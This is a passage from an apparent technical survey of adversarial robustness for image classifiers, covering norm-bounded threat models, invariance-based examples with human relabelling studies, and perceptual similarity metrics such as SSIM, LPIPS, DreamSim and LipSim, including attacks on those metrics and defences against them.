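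Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise. If every value gets uniform noise with the same σ of 0.5, even the certified L2 radius is below 0.005, however consistently f labels the noisy copies. Uniform noise fills a cube, and in high dimensions, shifting a cube slightly along every axis leaves almost no overlap with the original. Smoothing works best for L2 because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing one direction over another.

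### When the ball contains other classes

Randomised smoothing proves that a classifier's label won't change within a Euclidean ball around an image, but it can't prove that the true label stays the same there. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images altered so that the true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example.

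They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label, and misaligned otherwise. Park and colleagues tested a similar condition on whole datasets. L2 is misaligned, because a slightly rotated photograph can be farther from its original than a picture of something else is.

For an image where the distance is misaligned, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image with a different true label.

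- If the budget is at most ε*, there are harmless changes outside it, such as a small rotation. A classifier can pass the test and still get those wrong.
- If the budget is larger than ε*, the ball contains an image that truly belongs to another class. A classifier that passes the test must get that image wrong.

No radius avoids both problems, but using too small a ball is much less serious. It leaves the test incomplete, as Carlini and colleagues already concede, whereas too large a ball makes the test reward mistakes. Since ε* differs between images, a radius that suits most of a dataset can still be too large for some images.

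Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly aligned distance to replace the Euclidean one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to label any image correctly, because the example with the right label would always be the closest. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

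The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the norm-bounded threat model does not need an aligned distance. An aligned distance has to place every picture of a dog closer to other pictures of dogs than to any picture of a wolf. The threat model only requires images a very short distance apart to have the same label, and a measure can satisfy that without solving classification.

### Digits that people read differently

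Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the second problem occurs on MNIST, using L0 and L∞ budgets. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For L∞, they moved each pixel's value towards that of the other digit as far as the budget allowed. For L0, they copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One team member also altered digits by hand.

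Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

| Change to the digit | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

For at least a fifth of the MNIST digits tested, there is a readable digit of another class within an L∞ distance of 0.3, the standard perturbation budget. This budget had looked safe because the closest two training digits with different labels are more than twice that far apart, but MNIST contains only neatly centred and cleaned-up digits.

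Other researchers had certified one network at an L∞ budget of 0.4, proving that, for 87% of test digits, it gives every image within that budget the original digit's correct label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But many of those digits now showed something else, and the network's labels matched people's on only about 60% of the 100 (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the budget never alter a digit's correct label.

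Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people had relabelled after an automatic L∞ change of 0.3. An undefended network agreed with the new labels on 33% of the digits, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. Networks trained to withstand changes of only 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one. The digits had been changed by more than 0.1, so these networks had become insensitive to larger changes than their training required.

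None of these experiments used an L2 budget. Changing 26 pixels can move a digit by an L2 distance of up to 5.1, and changing every pixel by 0.4 moves it by 11.2. Both distances are far beyond the L2 budgets that researchers use for MNIST.

### How a network can be too robust and still accurate

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a network can ignore changes that matter to people and still score well. Suppose the true label depends only on the sign of one number, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. In the images researchers happened to collect, a second number, +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on the test set. No change smaller than 1 can alter its output, even though a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first number reverses the true label.

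On a benchmark that keeps the original labels, this classifier would score as both accurate and extremely robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the same role as the second number. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and barely changes under L∞ perturbations of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 by how many bright pixels it has.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a network against both kinds of error. They tested it on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

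| Training | Correct under an ordinary L∞ 0.3 attack | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary attacks only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of altered digit together | 79% | 71% |

Training on both together recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people, but lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks by about ten percentage points. It also required people to relabel 500 altered digits, which loses the convenience of automatically giving every image in a ball the same label. Each test used only 100 digits, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern matches what Tramèr and colleagues had found.

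### Does the same thing happen with photographs?

In two ImageNet examples, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, changing the images by L2 distances of 19 and 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm is almost invisible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will therefore miss the new object, while one that responds to every such change will also respond to the noise.

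They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because an attacker can paint over a small object with a small L2 change. That is true, but the usual ImageNet budget of 3 is only enough to cover an object three or four pixels wide. A distance of 19 is more than six times that budget.

The most direct evidence about a standard budget comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of test images under attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the highest score at the time. Three people then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images the network misclassified.

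On average, participants labelled about 64% of these images correctly. If they got all the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer fit their original labels. For 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

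Some of this is ordinary human error, because the same people also mislabelled some of the unaltered images. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered images than on the attacked ones, so perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked images would have occurred without any attack.

There are other reasons for caution. All three people belonged to the research team, a very small and unrepresentative sample. The attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to change what people see might alter more labels. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right is also generous.

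Still, the result suggests that an L∞ budget of 8/255 is too large for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images. The study doesn't show whether the L2 budget of 0.5 is also too large, because the L∞ budget allows changes that are much larger in L2 distance and nobody labelled images from an L2 attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with larger networks and more training data. Their estimates level off at about 90%, close to the human figure. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. The agreement is suggestive, but both figures depend on strong assumptions.

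They propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But this would correct only one kind of error, because they checked only the images on which the network had failed. If a perturbation within the budget turns a deer into a frog and the network still labels it a deer, that still counts as a success on the benchmark.

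### The benchmarks and the argument over keeping them

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved steadily, but it is far from perfect.

| Network | Budget | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | either | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | L∞ 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | L∞ 8/255 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | L∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
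| Best network from 2019 on RobustBench | L2 0.5 | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | L2 0.5 | 94.7% | 80.5% |

The leading L2 defence in 2020 was almost exactly as accurate on unaltered images as the undefended network, although it was trained with extra data. That weakens one of Gilmer and colleagues' objections, because the defence adds hardly any errors that a test set attack could exploit.

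Defending against L∞ attacks also reduces accuracy on unmodified images by less than it used to. Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking how often attackers would have to be present for a defence to be worthwhile. If attackers stay within the L∞ limit, the 2017 network makes fewer errors overall than the undefended one once about 15% of inputs are attacks. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the figure is about 1.5%.

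Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues for dropping the limit on the size of changes to an image. He says a classifier should give the right answer whether or not a person would notice the change, and that the focus on tiny changes has kept researchers working on types of network that may never be robust. He would allow any change that preserves the true label, including rotation and blur. This matches the real goal better, but someone then has to decide whether each altered image still has its original label.

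Experience with language models has made some researchers value the norm ball more. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to norm-bounded changes a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, but they also treat it as an example of a well-defined problem. It gave researchers a necessary condition for robustness that let them compare methods numerically. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input. Two of the paper's co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, have also given some of the clearest accounts of the norm ball's limits.

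*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper, describes how the field corrected itself. Researchers broke more than 50 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them. Public leaderboards with fixed attack settings then made results comparable and excluded defences that were too obscure to evaluate.

Even when the budget is well chosen, a weak attack inflates the robustness score, because an image is counted as robust whenever the attack misses a change that would fool the network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that tests of attacks have often been unreliable, and presents AttackBench, which ranks attacks under a common procedure. Better attacks can correct an inflated score, but not a budget that is too large, since a stronger attack at L∞ 8/255 may only find more images that people would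 relabel too.

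## Do other measures of image similarity work better?

L2 distance compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, and the same differences add the same amount to the distance regardless of the surrounding image. Some alternatives still compare pixel values but are less affected by small shifts or take the surrounding pixels into account. Others use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then measure the distance between those lists.

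### Tolerating small shifts

In the 1990s, Patrice Simard and colleagues proposed tangent distance for recognising handwritten digits. Shifting or rotating a digit gradually moves it along a curve in image space. Close to the original, a flat surface approximates all the images that small shifts, rotations and changes of size can produce. Tangent distance is the shortest L2 distance between the flat surfaces of two images x and y:

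min over a and b of ‖(x + T_x·a) − (y + T_y·b)‖.

T_x and T_y list how x and y change under each kind of small movement, and a and b are the amounts of movement. The approximation works only for movements that are small compared with the detail in the images, so blurring them first helps.

L2 squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the squares. The image Euclidean distance of Wang, Zhang and Feng (2005) also adds the product of the differences at every pair of pixels, with less weight the farther apart the pixels are. If a bright line moves by one pixel, the added brightness in its new position partly cancels the lost brightness in its old one. The measure is equivalent to blurring both images slightly and then taking the L2 distance.

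Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material and measures the least total work, meaning the amount moved times how far it moves, needed to turn one image into the other. Both images must have the same total brightness, so users often rescale them first, which discards any difference in overall brightness. Fine speckle also adds very little to the Wasserstein distance, because the extra brightness in one spot only has to move to a darker spot close by.

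The earlier example of black images with one white pixel shows how these measures differ. In L2, any two of these images are √2 apart. Image Euclidean distance, with its usual weights that fall off over about one pixel, puts two images 0.63 times as far apart when their white pixels are adjacent as when they are distant. Once the white pixels are about three pixels apart, separating them further makes almost no difference. Wasserstein distance equals the distance in pixels between the two white pixels.

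None of this solves the problem with the one-pixel stripes. The difference between the stripes and their shifted copy is exactly twice the difference between the stripes and plain grey, so image Euclidean distance still puts the grey image half as far from the stripes as the shifted copy. Wasserstein distance does too, since turning the stripes grey means moving half of the brightness by one pixel, while shifting them means moving all of it.

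### Comparing local structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and two colleagues published in 2004, compares small patches at the same position in both images. For each pair of patches it computes

SSIM = (2μ_x·μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance between the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

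SSIM distinguishes between changes with the same L2 distance. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and adding noise of plus or minus 0.05 each change the image by an L2 distance of 2.77. With the standard constants, SSIM is 0.995 for the brightening in a mid-grey patch. For the noise, it is about 0.97 in a strongly textured patch, but only 0.40 in a nearly smooth one. The noise results match Wang and Bovik's observation that noise looks severe on a face and almost disappears in texture.

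SSIM still compares matching positions, though. The shifted stripes score about −1 against the original stripes, and the grey image scores about 0, so SSIM also ranks the grey image as more similar.

### Comparing learned features

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS passes both images through a neural network such as AlexNet, in which each layer produces a vector of features for each position in the image. It scales each vector to length 1, multiplies each feature by a weight fitted to human judgements, and takes the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' vectors at each position. It then averages these distances over positions and adds up the averages from all the layers.

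LPIPS still uses Euclidean distance, but it compares features instead of pixel values. A feature may respond to an edge or a texture across a small area, so shifting the image slightly changes the feature less than it changes the pixels.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) compares statistics of each feature over the whole image, such as its mean. Two photographs of the same grass can then be close even if no blade is in the same place.

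DreamSim is meant for larger differences. For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues used image generators to make sets of three pictures that varied in things like pose, perspective and the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third. This dataset, called NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets according to *DiffSim* (2024). DreamSim joins the features of three large networks and fine-tunes them on these choices. The distance between two images is then 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, a thesis on the measure, reports that DreamSim depends mostly on foreground objects and content but is also sensitive to colour and layout.

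### Agreement with people

To test LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of 64×64 patches. In the main task, people saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts and the output of real image-processing software. A measure's score is the share of people who picked the version it rates as closer. If four out of five people picked the left patch, a measure that rates the left patch as closer scores 0.8, and one that rates the right patch as closer scores 0.2.

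*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) lists scores on the validation data and reports how often each measure was right on the 12,227 triplets where everyone agreed.

| Measure | Agreement, all 36,344 triplets | Correct where people were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 91.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 92.4% |

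People score 73.9% on this scale because they often disagree with one another, so the 6.6-point gap between L2 and LPIPS is larger than it looks. On the triplets where everyone agreed, L2 makes nearly three times as many mistakes as LPIPS. But L2 is still right on four out of five of them, so it carries a good deal of information about visual similarity.

SSIM scores surprisingly poorly for a measure designed around human vision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it wasn't built for images whose content may have moved slightly. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) also found that L2 and SSIM did about equally well on these data. A measure based on an older model of human vision, with fewer than 150 adjustable numbers, did considerably better than both, though worse than LPIPS. The same paper found that deep features underrate visible artefacts,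 probably because training for object recognition teaches a network to ignore distortions.

The features don't have to come from a network trained on labels. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures. Untrained networks did much worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are needed. It compares images by the L2 distance between simpler descriptions, obtained by predicting pixels from their neighbours.

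Newer comparisons favour DreamSim. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that DreamSim reacted less to corruptions people can't see than SSIM, LPIPS or a rescaled form of L2 did. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from real textures with pairs in which one crop was a generated imitation. DreamSim rated the two real crops as closer more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS did. The test assumes that people would also see the real crops as closer.

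### Coordinates or dimensions?

Feature distances help distinguish between the two explanations for L2's failure on photographs. If having thousands of dimensions made neighbours meaningless, Euclidean distance between long lists of features should fail too.

Park and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 features, about two thirds the number of pixel values in an image. They then gave each test image the label of its nearest training image. This label was correct 92.8% of the time using L2 distance between features, compared with about 35% using L2 distance between pixels. The choice of norm made little difference in feature space, where accuracy was between 90.9% and 92.8% for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. In pixel space, it ranged from 18% to 40%. The choice of coordinates matters much more here than the number of dimensions or the norm.

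The 92.8% result needs careful interpretation because the network learned its features from the class labels. Training draws the images of a class together, so looking up the nearest neighbour mostly repeats the network's prediction. With L1 distance, the nearest neighbour's label matched that prediction for 96.5% of unaltered test images. The 92.8% result therefore shows that Euclidean distance works in a high-dimensional space with well-separated clusters, as Beyer and colleagues predicted, but not that these features capture everything people notice. It is also consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' result that finding a distance perfectly aligned with the true labels would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier.

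Adversarial attacks reverse the advantage of measuring distance in feature space. Park and colleagues altered the test images within an L∞ budget of 8/255, which changes an image by at most 1.74 in L2. Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the undefended network's feature space fell from 92.8% to 0%. In the first layer, attacked and unaltered images were about equally easy to classify by their neighbours, but in deeper layers the attacked images were harder to classify. The network magnifies a small change in pixels until the image's features lie among those of another class.

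With ordinary adversarial training, classifying images by their nearest neighbours in feature space was correct for 81.9% of unaltered images and 48.7% of attacked ones. Park and colleagues then designed a training method that pulls the features of attacked images towards those of unaltered images from the same class. The resulting network correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered images and 57.8% of images under the same attack. Classifying by nearest neighbours in its feature space was somewhat less accurate than the network itself, at 83.0% and 53.8%.

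Pixel distance is poor at finding other pictures of the same thing, but a small change to an image has only a small effect on it. By the triangle inequality, changing an image by 0.5 in L2 distance alters its L2 distance to any other image by at most 0.5. Distances between an ordinary network's features have no useful limit of this kind.

### Attacking perceptual distances

An attacker can exploit this weakness to make similar images seem far apart or different images seem close. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) did both to LPIPS in *E-LPIPS*.

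They first added slight noise to a photograph and recorded the LPIPS distance between the noisy copy and the original. Then they moved the original as far as possible towards a completely different photograph without exceeding that LPIPS distance. The resulting images looked wildly different from the original and were about 16 times as far from it in L2 as the noisy copy was. An LPIPS ball can therefore contain harmful changes, just as a large L2 ball can.

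In the other direction, they kept the L2 change small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. With the version of LPIPS based on the VGG network, the altered image was about three times as far from its original as two different photographs typically are from each other, even though the change was hard to see.

Kettunen and colleagues then measured how unevenly LPIPS responds to tiny changes. In small images, a change in the most sensitive direction raised the distance about 112 million times as much as an equal change in the least sensitive one. For squared L2 distance that ratio is 1, which is too even to match human vision. LPIPS is too uneven, since changes in some directions barely affect it.

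Their fix, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescaling to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many repetitions. It also compares more of the network's layers and includes the pixels themselves, which adds a weighted L2 distance to the measure. Against E-LPIPS, the first attack could move images only about 3 times as far as the noisy copy. Its agreement with people was 69.2%, close to that of ordinary LPIPS.

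Ghildyal and Liu compared several measures under attack. For triplets where people's choice was unanimous, they altered the distorted image that was closer to the original until the measure preferred the other one. One attack could change each pixel value by up to about four grey levels, and another could change only a single pixel. The table covers triplets where the measure agreed with people before the attack.

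| Measure | Choices reversed by changing every value slightly | Choices reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that people wouldn't notice the changes but didn't run a new human study. Some of L2's reversals must have happened where the two distances were almost equal, since a small change can't reverse a large difference.

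They also tested other measures on images made to fool LPIPS with a spatial attack, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them. These images reversed 4% of L2's choices and 6% of DISTS's, but 21% of E-LPIPS's, so a repair that works against one attack doesn't necessarily work against another.

### Repairs and certificates

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, used adversarial training to make LPIPS more robust. While fitting the feature weights to human judgements, they altered one of the two distorted images to cause as many errors as possible. On distortions produced by neural networks, an L∞ attack of 8/255 lowered agreement with human judgements from 83.5% to 70.0% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS. This improvement was measured experimentally and is not guaranteed to hold against a stronger attack.

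*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure that comes with a guarantee, but first shows how fragile DreamSim is. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS triplets. After an attack moved the reference image by an L2 distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, and at a distance of 2 to 0.9%. On a 224×224 image, a distance of 0.5 is an RMS change of a third of a grey level. The resistance to invisible corruptions found in ordinary tests evidently doesn't extend to deliberate ones.

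They then trained a network f to imitate DreamSim's features, building it so that its output can never move farther than its input does. If every feature list has length 1, cosine similarity is the inner product of two lists, written ⟨ , ⟩. Changing image x by δ therefore changes its distance to image y by

|⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

This bound also gives a radius for each triplet within which LipSim's choice can't change. A version that agreed with people on 82.9% of triplets had the following certified scores.

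| L2 change to the reference image | Correct and certified |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 66.4% |
| 0.28 | 44.9% |
| 0.42 | 23.5% |

Known attacks do much less damage than these guarantees allow. A version that scored 85.6% without an attack still scored 72.2% under attack at an L2 distance of 2.

LipSim guarantees that no pixel change within a small L2 ball can alter its similarity judgement. The guarantee therefore still relies on L2, the distance that perceptual measures were supposed to replace. This is consistent because L2 is a poor guide to similarity only over long distances, while a limit of 0.14 or 0.42 safely restricts how much a photograph of this size can visibly change.

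### Training against a perceptual ball

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the L2 ball with an LPIPS ball. In their threat model, an attacker may make any change that keeps the feature distance from the original below a limit. They used a version of LPIPS without fitted weights:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of all the scaled features of image x.

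This ball has an irregular shape, so finding the worst image in it is harder than in an L2 ball. One attack takes small steps and corrects the image whenever it leaves the ball. A stronger attack penalizes leaving the ball and adjusts the size of the penalty. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster form of the stronger attack to alter the training images.

They tested the trained networks on other kinds of attacks, including one that bends the picture slightly and one that shifts its colours. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks.

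| Training | Unaltered | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1 | Bending | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS attacks | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The network trained on LPIPS attacks did best against the four attacks combined, although it had trained on none of them. Most of the gain over L2 training comes from the bending attack, which can move an image far in L2 without changing its appearance much. The LPIPS-trained network was less accurate on unaltered images and under L2 attacks. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the best perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks tested there, compared with 12.3% after L2 training.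 Its accuracy on unaltered images was less than three points lower.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS predicts what people notice. Participants saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed a difference (r = 0.94), while L2 distance correlated less strongly. These are averages for each attack, so individual images may fit less well. However, L2 attacks fooled classifiers more often than equally noticeable L∞, bending, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks.

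The defence is still weak against attacks limited by LPIPS itself. The stronger LPIPS attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy and the ImageNet-100 one to 2.4%. When the R-LPIPS team limited the attack by R-LPIPS instead, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 0.2%. They set the limit at 0.5 for both measures, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same change, so the R-LPIPS limit probably allowed larger changes. They showed example images that look unaltered but didn't test whether people could see the changes.

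### Where the usual budgets fall on a perceptual scale

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) and *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) report LPIPS distances for alterations meant to protect pictures from unwanted use by AI systems. The table covers alterations within an L∞ budget of 2/255 or 8/255.

| Change | LPIPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ 2/255 | 0.010 | *Beyond User-Side Defenses* |
| L∞ 8/255, fine grain | 0.104 | *Unlearnable Faces* |
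| L∞ 8/255, broad smooth pattern | 0.161 | *Unlearnable Faces* |
| L∞ 8/255, regular generated pattern | 0.240 | *Unlearnable Faces* |

The distances at 8/255 are about 10 to 24 times the distance at 2/255, although the budget is only four times as large. This is roughly what one would expect, because LPIPS adds up squared differences, so making a small change four times as strong raises it about sixteenfold. (The two papers used different images, so the comparison is only approximate.)

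Changes within the same budget vary widely in LPIPS distance. In *Unlearnable Faces*, the fine grain and the broad smooth pattern both changed the faces by a little under 6 grey levels RMS, so their L2 distances were almost equal, but the LPIPS distance was about 55% larger for the smooth pattern.

A low LPIPS distance doesn't prove that a change is invisible. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much an attack with a fixed L1 budget could change any single value. The attacks remained nearly as successful, and in selected ImageNet tests the altered images had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances. Shirian and colleagues treat this only as evidence of less measured distortion. Showing that people can't see the change would require a test with human viewers.
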